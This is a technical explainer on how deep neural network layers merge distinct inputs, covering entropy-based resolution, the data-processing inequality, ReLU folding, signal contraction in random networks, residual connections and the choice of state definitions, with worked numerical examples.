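# How deep neural networks merge distinct inputs across their layers, and how to measure it

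## What it means for deep layers to merge inputs

A deep neural network is a program that transforms an input, such as an image or a sentence, in a series of steps called layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations of the previous layer. Usually the unit takes a weighted sum of these and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights. Layers near the input are called shallow, and layers near the output are called deep. An input's state at a layer is the list of activations it produces there. Researchers sometimes use a discrete label as the state instead, such as a record of which units are on.

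Two inputs merge when they have different states at one layer and the same state at a later layer. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs must do some merging by the end, because thousands of different photographs must produce the answer "cat". It is less obvious how much merging happens inside the network, and how early.

Song, Marsili and Jo (2018), in *Resolution and Relevance Trade-offs in Deep Learning*, proposed that networks merge inputs throughout their layers. They described this as "a coarse-graining process", in which inputs with distinct states in shallow layers end up with identical states in deep ones. Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with one that makes fewer distinctions, as a road map shows towns but not houses. They suppose that inputs in the same state share features, and that the number of inputs in a state measures how generic those features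 are.

### The network behind the original claim

Song and colleagues worked mainly with deep belief networks, which are built from Boltzmann machines, a model from statistical physics. The Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) explains that a Boltzmann machine has visible units, which hold the data, and hidden units, which do not. An energy formula gives each overall pattern of unit values a probability, and training adjusts the connections to make the patterns in the training data as probable as possible. A restricted Boltzmann machine has one visible and one hidden layer, with no connections inside a layer. Given the visible values, each hidden unit is therefore set independently of the others, to 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and otherwise to 0, where z is the unit's bias plus the weighted sum of the visible values. A deep belief network is a stack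 of these restricted machines. Hinton's *Deep belief networks* (2009) describes training them one at a time, using the hidden values of each machine as the data for the next. After training, a single upward pass gives each input a string of zeros and ones at every hidden layer.

Such strings make convenient states because any two are either equal or not. The main network of Song and colleagues had 784 visible units, one for each pixel of a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection, and ten hidden layers that narrowed from 500 units to 5. Five binary units have only 2⁵ = 32 possible states, so the 60,000 training images had to share at most 32 states at the last layer, whatever the network had learned. The heavy merging in this network's deepest layers is therefore partly due to their small size. Training affects which images merge and, as Song and colleagues found, how gradually they merge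 from layer to layer.

### Why groups can join but never split

Two inputs in a set belong to the same group at a layer if they have the same state there. Every input belongs to exactly one group, so the groups partition the set.

Suppose the next layer's state is a function f of this layer's state alone. If two inputs share the state s, the next layer computes f(s) for both, so inputs that have merged stay merged up to the output. Two groups with different states s and t merge if f(s) = f(t). Each layer's partition is therefore either the same as the previous layer's or coarser.

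The table follows eight equally likely inputs, a to h, through three layers. The last column is about a yes-or-no label, which is "yes" for g and h and "no" for the other six.

| Layer | Groups that share a state | Resolution | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h (all separate) | 3 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 2 | abcd, ef, g, h | 1.75 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 3 | abcd, efgh | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |

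The resolution column is an entropy, which measures uncertainty as the average number of bits needed to record an outcome. If k of the M inputs share a state, that state costs −log₂(k/M) bits: frequent states are cheap and rare ones expensive. Averaging this cost over all the inputs gives the quantity that Song and colleagues call resolution:

H[s] = −Σ (kₛ/M) log₂(kₛ/M)

Here kₛ is the number of inputs in state s, and the sum runs over all the states that occur. At layer 2, half the inputs are in a state that takes 1 bit to identify, a quarter are in a state that takes 2 bits, and a quarter are in states that take 3 bits, which averages to 1.75. Resolution is highest, at log₂ M, when every input has its own state, and it is zero when all inputs share one. When two groups merge, the number of bits falls for every input in both groups and stays the same for the other inputs. Resolution therefore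 cannot rise from one layer to the next, as long as each layer's state is a function of the previous layer's state. The "relevance" in the paper's title is a different quantity, the entropy of the group sizes, which can rise or fall.

Marsili and Roudi (2022), in *Quantifying relevance in learning and inference*, stress that resolution computed from a dataset describes that sample. It is a biased estimate of the entropy of the wider population, and the bias is severe when data are scarce. With 60,000 images, resolution cannot exceed about 15.9 bits, even if the layer could tell apart far more images. Resolutions from datasets of different sizes are not directly comparable, and Song and colleagues divide theirs by log M when they plot them.

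### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an input X and a layer's state T, it is I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), where H(X|T) is the average uncertainty about the input that remains after learning the state. In the example, H(X) is 3 bits. At layer 2, the state leaves 2 bits of uncertainty for inputs a to d, 1 bit for e and f, and none for g and h. The average is 1.25 bits, so the mutual information is 1.75 bits, the same as the resolution. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) point out in *Information Bottleneck* that the two are always equal when the input completely determines the state.

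The data-processing inequality is a general theorem about chains of variables. If T₂ depends on X only through T₁, then I(X;T₂) cannot exceed I(X;T₁), so no processing of T₁ can restore information about X that T₁ has lost. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) applied the inequality to the layers of a network in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. The inequality holds for information about the correct label as well as the input.

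The last column of the table gives an example in which the label has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Layer 2 keeps all 0.81 bits, even though a, b, c and d have already merged, because those four inputs have the same label. Layer 3 merges g and h with e and f. The two labels are now equally likely for those four inputs, which leaves an average of half a bit of uncertainty across all inputs and only 0.31 bits of information about the label. Every later layer has at most 0.31 bits.

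### When the rule fails

The argument about groups holds only if each state is a function of the previous state, which is not the case in some common situations.

One is a layer with randomness. The hidden units of a restricted Boltzmann machine switch on at random, so two inputs with the same state at one layer can have different states at the next. In the extreme case, all inputs have the same state at one layer, and each is randomly given one of two equally likely states at the next. Resolution then rises from zero to about one bit, although the new states carry no information about the input. The data-processing inequality still holds because mutual information subtracts the noise: I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X). The appendix of *Improving the Trainability of Deep Neural Networks through Layerwise Batch-Entropy Regularization* (2022) describes H(T|X) as information from outside the input, which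 is zero in a deterministic network.

Song and colleagues removed the randomness by thresholding, setting a hidden unit to 1 if its probability of switching on was above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. They report that this made little difference after training, since most of the probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. Before training, many of them can lie near 0.5, and thresholding sometimes changed the statistics, so differences between their trained and untrained networks may partly reflect the thresholding.

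Merged inputs can also split again when the states are labels that a researcher assigns to real-valued activations. Suppose a unit is labeled "low" below 0.5 and "high" above it. Two inputs with activations of 0.1 and 0.4 are both "low". If the next layer doubles its input, the activations become 0.2 and 0.8, and the labels differ. The group splits because the next layer uses the activations, not the labels. Geiger (2020) notes in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that the data-processing inequality need not hold for estimates from such labels, and cites an experiment by Schiemer and Ye in which it visibly did not. Throughout training, the labels gave a higher information estimate for the fourth hidden layer, which had 12 units, than for the third, which had 2, because 12 units allow many more possible labels.

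This matters for the original claim because Song and colleagues also turned the real-valued activations of two ordinary kinds of classifier into binary labels to show that their results extended beyond deep belief networks. Those labels need not form nested groups. Lorenzen and colleagues avoided this problem by having each layer round its activations to a small set of values before passing them on, so the states they counted were the ones the next layer received.

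A third exception is a connection that skips layers. *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (2021) studies an image network in which some deep layers receive data directly from shallow ones, and confirms experimentally that some of the layer-by-layer inequalities fail there. Two inputs can become identical at a middle layer and differ again at a later one. Counting everything passed forward at a given depth as part of the state solves this problem. A layer that adds its result to its own input does not cause the problem, since the sum is still a function of that input.

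### Exact merging, near-merging and renormalisation

In networks with real-valued activations, two inputs usually don't have exactly the same state. Geiger notes that most such networks give every input in a dataset its own state at every layer, for almost any choice of weights. A narrow layer doesn't force inputs to merge the way 5 binary units did, because a single real number can take infinitely many values. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that networks can keep information about the input in arbitrarily fine variations of their activations, even when deeper layers have fewer units.

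Near-merging is a separate property, in which two states come so close that nobody could tell them apart at a stated precision or noise level. Whether states nearly merge depends on the precision, so a claim of near-merging is incomplete without one. Much of the apparent conflict in the literature arises because the same network can merge nearly everything under coarse rounding and nothing under fine rounding.

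The comparison with physics goes further than either. The renormalisation group, or RG, is a method for working out how a system with very many parts behaves at larger and larger scales. The standard example is a grid of tiny magnets, or spins. A physicist replaces each small block of spins with a single averaged spin, rescales the new grid to match the old one, and repeats, tracking how the strengths of the interactions change at each step. Quantities that shrink under repeated steps are called irrelevant, and as they shrink, the large-scale description loses fine detail. Quantities that grow are called relevant. A description that a further step leaves unchanged is a fixed point. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) divides a renormalisation step into the same two parts as this example, coarse-graining (here, averaging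 the blocks) and rescaling.

A network could merge inputs at every layer and still not resemble the renormalization group (RG) in any useful sense, because merging supplies at most RG's coarse-graining step. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, proposed a precise correspondence between one form of RG and networks built from restricted Boltzmann machines. Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *Towards quantifying information flows*, reply that the formal analogy holds for any hierarchical statistical model and does not explain how networks learn, because training changes a network's couplings, whereas a fixed rule determines the couplings in an RG step. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) adds that earlier coarse-graining schemes for trained networks had no rescaling step. Without rescaling,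 one cannot properly determine which quantities grow and which shrink.

### What merging means for interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal activations, and exact merging allows a firm conclusion about that behaviour. If two inputs have the same state at some layer, and the later layers are deterministic and receive only that state, the network must produce the same output for both. For example, if a language model had exactly the same state for a safety test and a real request, no later layer could treat the two differently. It is therefore worth testing directly whether language models ever merge prompts in this way.

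The reverse inference is much weaker, since a difference between two states may have no effect on anything the network does. How easily a distinction can be read also doesn't establish whether it has survived. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from a layer's activations, and a probe may do better on a deep layer than on a shallow one. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because a deep layer can make a property easier to read without containing more information about it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of the information that an observer with limited computing power can extract, and computation can increase this measure. A probe that fails may be too weak to find a distinction that is still there. Two nearly merged states may differ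 only in the fourth decimal place, but a later layer with large enough weights can amplify that difference until it changes the output.

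## How a layer can give two inputs the same state

A layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function, often followed by pooling, normalisation and rounding. Each of these steps can map two different inputs to exactly the same output. A stack of layers can also bring states closer and closer together without making any two equal, even before training.

### Weighted sums that cancel a difference

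In matrix notation, the weighted sums are Wx, where x is the list of incoming activations and W holds the weights. The null space of W is the set of directions v for which Wv = 0. If two inputs differ by such a v, they merge, because W(x + v) = Wx. For example, a single unit that adds its two inputs has the null direction (1, −1):

- (1, 3) → 1 + 3 = 4
- (2, 2) → 2 + 2 = 4

If a layer has n inputs and m outputs, with m smaller than n, its weight matrix has at least n − m independent null directions, along which the input can change without changing the matrix's output. Two photographs merge this way only if their difference lies exactly in the null space, which almost never happens with real-valued data.

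A layer with n binary inputs and m binary outputs must merge some inputs if m is smaller than n, as in the narrow binary layers of Song and colleagues' network. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies how hard it is to find merged inputs in random layers of this kind. If each output is the sign of a weighted sum, known algorithms find merged pairs even when m is slightly larger than n. For an activation function that flips its sign at many random thresholds, Benedetti and colleagues prove that a broad class of step-by-step algorithms almost always fails to find merged inputs that differ substantially. Failing to find a merged pair is therefore weak evidence that a layer has none.

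### ReLU sets negative values to zero

The ReLU function, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Applied to two units, it gives:

- (−1, 2) → (0, 2)
- (−3, 2) → (0, 2)

Any other negative number in the first position would give the same result. ReLU therefore merges whole ranges of inputs, and ordinary data can fall into them without any coincidence. If every unit in a layer is off for two inputs, the layer gives both the all-zero state.

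Extra width can make a layer injective, meaning that it never gives two different inputs the same output. *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (2026) considers layers with independent, normally distributed weights, and finds that a layer with n input values is injective exactly when every input direction leaves at least n units on. The weighted sums of n such units are enough to work out the n input values. If fewer are on, the input can move slightly in some direction without changing any of those sums.

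Without biases, a unit that is on for x is off for −x. The inputs x and −x therefore need separate sets of n units, so the layer needs at least 2n units. That number is enough if the layer outputs both relu(x) and relu(−x), because subtracting the second from the first recovers x.

A layer with random weights needs more units. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that a large random layer is very probably not injective if it has fewer than about 3.4 outputs per input. *Deep ReLU networks* (2024) calculates upper bounds on the width needed for weak injectivity. The first layer needs at most about 6.70 outputs per input, and the next three need to expand the width by factors of at most about 1.23, 1.15 and 1.07. At these bounds, the first layer adds the most width, and the next three raise the total to about 10.1 units per input.

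### Pooling and normalisation

Image networks often use pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring activations with one number. Max pooling keeps the largest:

- (5, 1) → 5
- (2, 5) → 5

Max pooling reduces (1, 5) to 5, which loses the position of the 5 and the other value. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) points out that a network can repeat this kind of merging at every layer, so that patches of the image containing the same feature in slightly different places are merged. Average pooling is a weighted sum, so it merges inputs whose difference lies in its null space. For example, (1, 5) and (3, 3) both average to 3.

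Normalisation keeps activations within a standard range. A common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides the results by their root mean square:

- (1, 3) → subtract 2 → (−1, 1) → divide by 1 → (−1, 1)
- (4, 10) → subtract 7 → (−3, 3) → divide by 3 → (−1, 1)

Subtracting the mean merges states that differ by the same amount in every unit, and dividing merges states that differ only in scale. Another version, RMSNorm, only divides. Programs usually add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, so states that differ only in scale become only nearly equal.

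### Rounding to finite precision

Computers store each activation with a limited number of binary digits. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, list the common formats. After the leading digit, bfloat16 keeps 7 binary digits, float16 keeps 10, and two popular 8-bit formats keep 2 or 3. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart, or about 0.008, and the computer rounds to the nearest one:

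- 1.001 → 1
- 1.003 → 1

These two numbers stay distinct in float16. The gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers widen as the numbers grow. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart, so adding either 0.3 or 0.9 to 256 gives 256.

The order of addition also affects the result. In bfloat16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because 257 lies halfway between two numbers the format can represent and the tie rule rounds it down each time. But 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Park and colleagues note that graphics processors often add in an order that depends on the hardware. The same input can therefore have slightly different states on two machines, so a test for exact equality should use the same hardware and software settings for every input.

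Park and colleagues prove that low-precision networks with many common activation functions, including ReLU, can still distinguish every pair of stored inputs if the weights are suitable. Rounding matters most when the states are already close. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) describes how two long, almost identical texts can end up with final states in a language model that are too close for the number format to separate.

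### Folding: how depth multiplies merging

ReLU and a null space can work together to fold the range of inputs, as one folds a strip of paper. Take the function

t(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 1/2)

for inputs between 0 and 1. Up to 1/2, the second ReLU is off and t(x) = 2x. Above 1/2, both are on and t(x) = 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x. The output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so x and 1 − x always have the same output. A second application folds the result again:

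| x | t(x) | t(t(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The two ReLU units keep 0.2 and 0.8 distinct, with outputs (0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.3). The next layer merges the two inputs when it combines these outputs with the weights 2 and −4. The outputs differ by (0.6, 0.3), which is a null direction of those weights because 2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.

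Each further fold doubles the number of inputs that share an output. After three folds, eight inputs reach 0.8: 0.1, 0.15, 0.35, 0.4, 0.6, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.9. But inputs on the same side of a fold move apart. The inputs 0.20 and 0.21 become 0.40 and 0.42, then 0.80 and 0.84. A network can therefore merge distant inputs while making neighbouring ones easier to tell apart.

Montúfar and colleagues built a general version of this. They say that a layer "identifies" two regions of inputs if it maps both onto the same set of outputs. In their construction, p ReLU units fold one input axis into p overlapping pieces. With n₀ inputs and n units per layer, where n is a multiple of n₀, each layer identifies (n/n₀)^n₀ regions, and these numbers multiply from layer to layer. Anything a later layer computes is then repeated in every merged region.

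They used this to show the advantage of depth. A ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces. They proved that, with one input variable, some network with ten layers of two units computes a function with at least 2⁹ × 3 = 1,536 pieces. A network with all 20 units in one layer can produce at most 21.

These results hold for well-chosen weights. Small changes to the weights do not reduce the number of pieces, but Montúfar and colleagues acknowledge that random weights may be very unlikely to produce so many. In a trained network, they also took two inputs that activated one hidden unit to a similar degree and adjusted one input until the activations matched exactly. This shows merging at one unit, but the layer's whole state may still differ between the two inputs. According to *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), networks in practice use far fewer combinations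 of on and off units than the theoretical maximum.

Folding, like any merging, loses information about a label only if it joins inputs with different labels. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* defines "routing loss" as the information about the label that remains in the record of which units are on or off but is missing from the activations. If 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely inputs and the label indicates whether the input is above 1/2, the first fold merges the two inputs and loses the full bit of information about the label.

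### Contraction in random networks

Two inputs can also reach nearly identical states without merging exactly. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out when this happens in wide networks with random weights. In their model, each weight has mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in the previous layer. Each bias, a constant that the unit adds to its weighted sum, has mean zero and variance σ_b².

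Let h be a unit's value before it applies its nonlinear function φ. In a wide layer, h is a sum of many independent random terms, so its values across the units follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Call its variance q. The next layer's variance is

q_next = σ_w² E[φ(√q·z)²] + σ_b²

where z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over z. For the S-shaped function tanh, q often settles at a fixed value q* within about four layers.

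Now put two inputs through the same network. Their values of h at each unit form a correlated pair, u₁ and u₂, with correlation c. Both inputs pass through the same weights and receive the same biases, so once their variances have settled at q*, the correlation at the next layer is

c_next = (σ_w² E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*

Identical inputs have c = 1 and keep it. To see what happens to nearly identical inputs, consider a small difference d between their values at one unit. The function φ turns it into about φ′(h)·d, where φ′ is the slope of φ. The next layer's weights add up many such differences, and the shared bias cancels. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean squared difference, and with it 1 − c, by roughly

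χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q*·z)²]

If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and inputs become more alike with depth. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains that the biases, which are the same for every input, then outweigh the part of the signal that depends on the input. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and close inputs move apart until their correlation settles at a value below 1. Poole and colleagues simulated tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer, and the results closely matched these predictions. Correlations typically took about 20 layers to settle.

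In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) used this to define a depth scale, ξ. In the ordered phase, 1 − c eventually shrinks in proportion to e^(−l/ξ) over l layers, where ξ = −1/ln χ. At the boundary between the phases, where χ = 1, ξ becomes infinite and 1 − c shrinks as a power of the depth, which is much slower than exponential decay.

### A case with numbers

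ReLU makes the calculation easy because its slope is 1 for half of the values and 0 for the other half, which gives χ = σ_w²/2. Take σ_w² = 1.6 and σ_b² = 0.2. Then χ = 0.8, and the variance settles where q* = 0.8q* + 0.2, so q* = 1. For ReLU, the average in the correlation formula has a known exact form, and the formula becomes

c_next = 0.2 + 0.8 × [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π

Two inputs with no correlation at some layer then converge as follows:

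| Further layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation c | 0 | 0.455 | 0.663 | 0.893 | 0.976 | 0.998 | 0.9998 |

The depth scale is −1/ln 0.8, or about 4.5 layers. After 30 layers, the difference between the two states is about 2% of their length.

Schoenholz and colleagues tested how this affects training, using networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Networks were trainable up to a depth of roughly 6ξ, regardless of dataset or training method. Over that depth, 1 − c shrinks by a factor of about e⁶, or 400. For the ReLU example, the same rule would give a limit of about 27 layers, although the paper's theory covers bounded functions such as tanh. In ReLU networks with σ_w² above 2, the variance grows without limit.

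An untrained network in the ordered phase makes all inputs alike, so a measurement showing that states grow closer with depth is not on its own evidence of learned coarse-graining. The minimum control is to repeat the measurement on the same architecture with its initial random weights. Comparing pairs that share a label with pairs that don't also helps, because random contraction does not depend on labels.

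Dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen units, makes the states of two copies of the same input drift apart when different units are switched off for each copy. Schoenholz and colleagues found that dropping even 1% of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. Dropout should be off when measuring merging, or identical inputs will appear to differ.

### What residual connections change

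Most modern deep networks use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The state x becomes x + f(x), where f is the layer's own computation, known as the branch. Adding x makes merging less likely but does not rule it out. For example, if f(x) = −relu(x), the inputs 1 and 3 both become 0. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) makes a similar point about the matrix of states in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. An update can cancel the matrix completely, but a random update almost never does.

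Residual connections also slow contraction. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, analysed random residual networks without normalisation. With tanh, each layer adds a roughly constant amount to the squared length of the state, so layer l contributes about 1/l of the total and affects the angle between two states less than the layer before. The gap between the cosine of that angle and its final value shrinks as a power of depth between l^(−0.36) and l^(−0.5). Reducing this gap tenfold therefore requires at least a hundred times the depth, whereas the plain ReLU example needs about ten more layers.

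Yang and Schoenholz found that in residual networks with ReLU, the cosine between two inputs' states still tends to 1, with the gap shrinking as 1/l², but the states grow exponentially longer, so the ordinary distance between them increases. When they trained such networks on MNIST, distance predicted test accuracy well, while the behaviour of the cosine did not predict performance in any of their experiments. A claim that inputs "converge" in a residual network should therefore specify whether it concerns angle or distance.

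*Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) reviews the common practice of multiplying each residual branch by about 1/√L in a network of L layers. With independent random weights, larger factors make the activations explode as depth increases. Smaller factors turn the whole network into the identity map, which merges no inputs but only returns them unchanged.

The position of the normalisation step also matters. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) compared two arrangements in networks built from the feedforward blocks of transformers. Pre-Norm, the usual choice today, normalises only the input to each branch and leaves the running sum x unchanged. Post-Norm, the original design, normalises the sum after each addition. Everett measured the effective rank of the network's derivatives, which is roughly the number of directions in which a small change to the input still affects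 the output. The effective rank in untrained networks levelled off with depth under Pre-Norm and collapsed under Post-Norm.

Everett found that the main cause of the loss of rank was the strength of each branch relative to the running sum. The directions that normalisation removes accounted for at most 0.4% of the full rank. Under Pre-Norm, the sum grows, so later branches change it less and less. Post-Norm keeps resetting the sum to a standard size, so every branch continues to remove directions. The effect carried over to training on CIFAR-10, where accuracy dropped towards the 10% expected from guessing when the effective rank had fallen to 1–2% of the network's width. A drawback of Pre-Norm is that its deep layers do little.

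Even with residual connections, the states of all inputs can end up pointing in nearly the same direction. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a branch that ends in ReLU adds a positive average to every unit, whatever the input. These shared contributions line up across layers, so their sum grows in proportion to depth, while the sum of the parts specific to each input grows only as the square root of depth. In Everett's untrained 512-layer networks with one weight matrix per branch, a single shared direction accounted for almost all of the states' squared length. Adding a second matrix after the ReLU, as transformers do, cut that share to 70%, because each layer's average then points in an unrelated direction. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) finds that sufficiently strong residual connections stop attention layers, which mix information between the words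 of a text, from making the words' states identical.

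## Choosing what counts as the same state

Whether two inputs have merged depends on the rule for deciding that two states are the same. Researchers use several rules, and the same network can appear to merge two inputs under one rule but not under another.

### Exact equality and binary units

The strictest rule counts two inputs as having the same state only if every activation is equal. It needs no settings and, under the conditions given earlier, guarantees that all later layers compute the same values for both inputs. It usually finds no merging in real-valued networks, but *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* describes five small networks, trained to classify breast tumours, in which 23–78% of the 114 test samples had exactly the same state at the last hidden layer. For all these samples, every unit in an earlier layer was off. In four of the five networks, almost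 all the merged samples had the same diagnosis.

Testing for exact equality detects merging far more often in networks with binary hidden units than in networks with real-valued ones. The next layer of a binary network also receives the same zeros and ones that the researcher counts, so the states come from the network rather than from a grouping the researcher chose. However, few networks in use today have binary units.

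### Thresholds and activation patterns

A researcher can make real-valued activations binary by choosing a threshold. In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) used 0.5 for sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. They expected activations to move away from 0.5 towards 0 or 1 because the sigmoid function is steepest where its output is 0.5. For ReLU units, zero is the natural threshold because the unit switches on there.

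A layer's activation pattern is the set of its ReLU units that are on. It doesn't include how strongly they are on, so the states (0.2, 0) and (0.4, 0) have the same pattern.

The accumulated pattern records which units are on or off in all the layers so far. If two inputs share it, each unit is either off for both or computes a weighted sum with the same weights for both, so the layers so far apply the same linear map plus a constant, Ax + c, to both inputs. Accumulated patterns therefore divide the input space into regions, each with one such map. Different regions can have the same map, as *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) points out. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives the example of a layer that is entirely off, which makes the output constant whatever the earlier pattern was.

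*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that the average number of activation patterns in an untrained network is at most about the number of units raised to the power of the number of input dimensions. With one input dimension, the number of patterns grows no faster than the number of units, whereas ideal folding doubles it at every layer. MNIST images have 784 pixels, which makes the limit so high that every image in the dataset can have its own pattern.

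### Bins, distances and clusters

Binning divides the range of each activation into intervals and treats activations in the same interval as equal. It keeps some information about magnitude, but the result depends on how wide the intervals are. It also treats two almost identical activations as different if they fall on either side of a boundary.

A distance rule avoids these boundaries by treating two states as the same if they are closer than a stated noise level. This suits claims about near-merging, but it does not divide inputs into groups. With a noise level of 0.05, an activation of 0.04 matches both 0 and 0.08, but 0 and 0.08 do not match each other. Resolution, the entropy of the groups, is therefore undefined until the researcher adds a rule for forming groups.

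Clustering is one way to decide which states count as the same. The k-means method places k centres among the states and assigns each state to the nearest one. The researcher chooses k, so the number of groups is not a finding about the network. Song and colleagues applied k-means to the MNIST images themselves, with k between 4 and 16,384, as a comparison for their network's groups. Other methods build clusters around the points where states are locally densest. With both approaches, whether two inputs are grouped together can depend on which other inputs are in the dataset.

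### Four inputs with one output and four patterns

The folding network described earlier, which gives the inputs 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 the same output, shows how much the choice matters. In the table, 1 means a unit is on and 0 means it is off.

| Input | Layer 1 activations | Layer 1 pattern | Layer 2 activations | Layer 2 pattern | Accumulated pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.2, 0) | 10 | (0.4, 0) | 10 | 10 10 | 0.8 |
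| 0.3 | (0.3, 0) | 10 | (0.6, 0.1) | 11 | 10 11 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | (0.7, 0.2) | 11 | (0.6, 0.1) | 11 | 11 11 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | (0.8, 0.3) | 11 | (0.4, 0) | 10 | 11 10 | 0.8 |

The network merges its inputs when states are defined by activations, with four states at layer 1, two at layer 2 and one at the output. When states are defined by accumulated patterns, the inputs separate from two groups at layer 1 into four at layer 2. The single-layer patterns form two groups at both layers, but the inputs are grouped differently at each layer.

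Each layer adds digits to the accumulated pattern and removes none, so groups can split but never merge. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the accumulated pattern is not a function of the current layer's activations. The inputs 0.2 and 0.8 have the same activations at layer 2, so they also have the same activations at every later layer. A researcher can distinguish them only by keeping a record of layer 1.

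Measuring how much accumulated patterns differ can still reveal folding. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, follow a straight path through the input space and count the units whose on-off values differ between patterns. In the table, the accumulated patterns differ from the pattern for 0.2 by 0, 1, 2 and then 1 digits. The drop from 2 to 1 shows that the path has folded back.

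### The same reversal in trained networks

Gilpin (2018), in *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*, trained 2,560 networks to learn the rules of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Each network had 12 hidden layers of 100 ReLU units and learned one rule. The rule determined each cell's next value, 0 or 1, from a 3 × 3 block of cells. Such a block has only 2⁹ = 512 possible arrangements, so Gilpin could test every possible input.

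Across the whole network, the patterns had an entropy of about 9 bits, the maximum for 512 equally likely inputs, so practically every input had its own pattern, even for the rule that always outputs 0. The early layers already gave each input a different pattern, so adding later layers to the pattern could not merge any inputs. But the entropy of single-layer patterns fell in the deeper layers, and it fell more for simpler rules. The two definitions therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same networks merge the same inputs. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because Gilpin tested every input.

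Studies of image classifiers show the same contrast. Davel and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and on FMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They calculated the perplexity of the single-layer patterns for each layer and class. Perplexity is the effective number of patterns, calculated as e^H, where H is the entropy in natural units. It is 1 if all the images in a class share a pattern and equals the number of images if each has its own. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, perplexity was close to 1,000 (the number of test images per class) in the first two layers and close to 1 in the later ones. Because they calculated perplexity within each class, it cannot show whether different classes share patterns.

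In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) used patterns from all layers together and found almost no merging when inputs counted as the same only if their patterns matched exactly. Their "redundancy ratio", (n − m)/n for n examples that fall into m regions, was close to zero for several standard image networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Grouping the same patterns by cluster instead showed strong merging by class. K-means recovered the digit with at least 98% accuracy in four of the five MNIST networks for which they reported it.

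The redundancy ratio also depends on the choice of inputs. It rose above 0.8 when He and colleagues gave random points from a ball of radius 1 to networks trained on MNIST. They suggest that training shrinks regions near the data but has little effect on those far away. The random points were also much closer together than the MNIST images, typically about 1.4 apart compared with about 10, so more of them would fall in the same region anyway.

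### Routing information and routing loss

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* connects the two views with an exact formula. Let Y be the correct label, T the activations at a layer and Π the accumulated pattern up to that layer. Then

I(Y;T) = I(Y;Π) + I(Y;T|Π) − I(Y;Π|T)

The terms on the right are:

- routing information, I(Y;Π): what the input's region reveals about the label
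- within-region information, I(Y;T|Π): what the activations add once the region is known
- routing loss, I(Y;Π|T): what the region would add once the activations are known.

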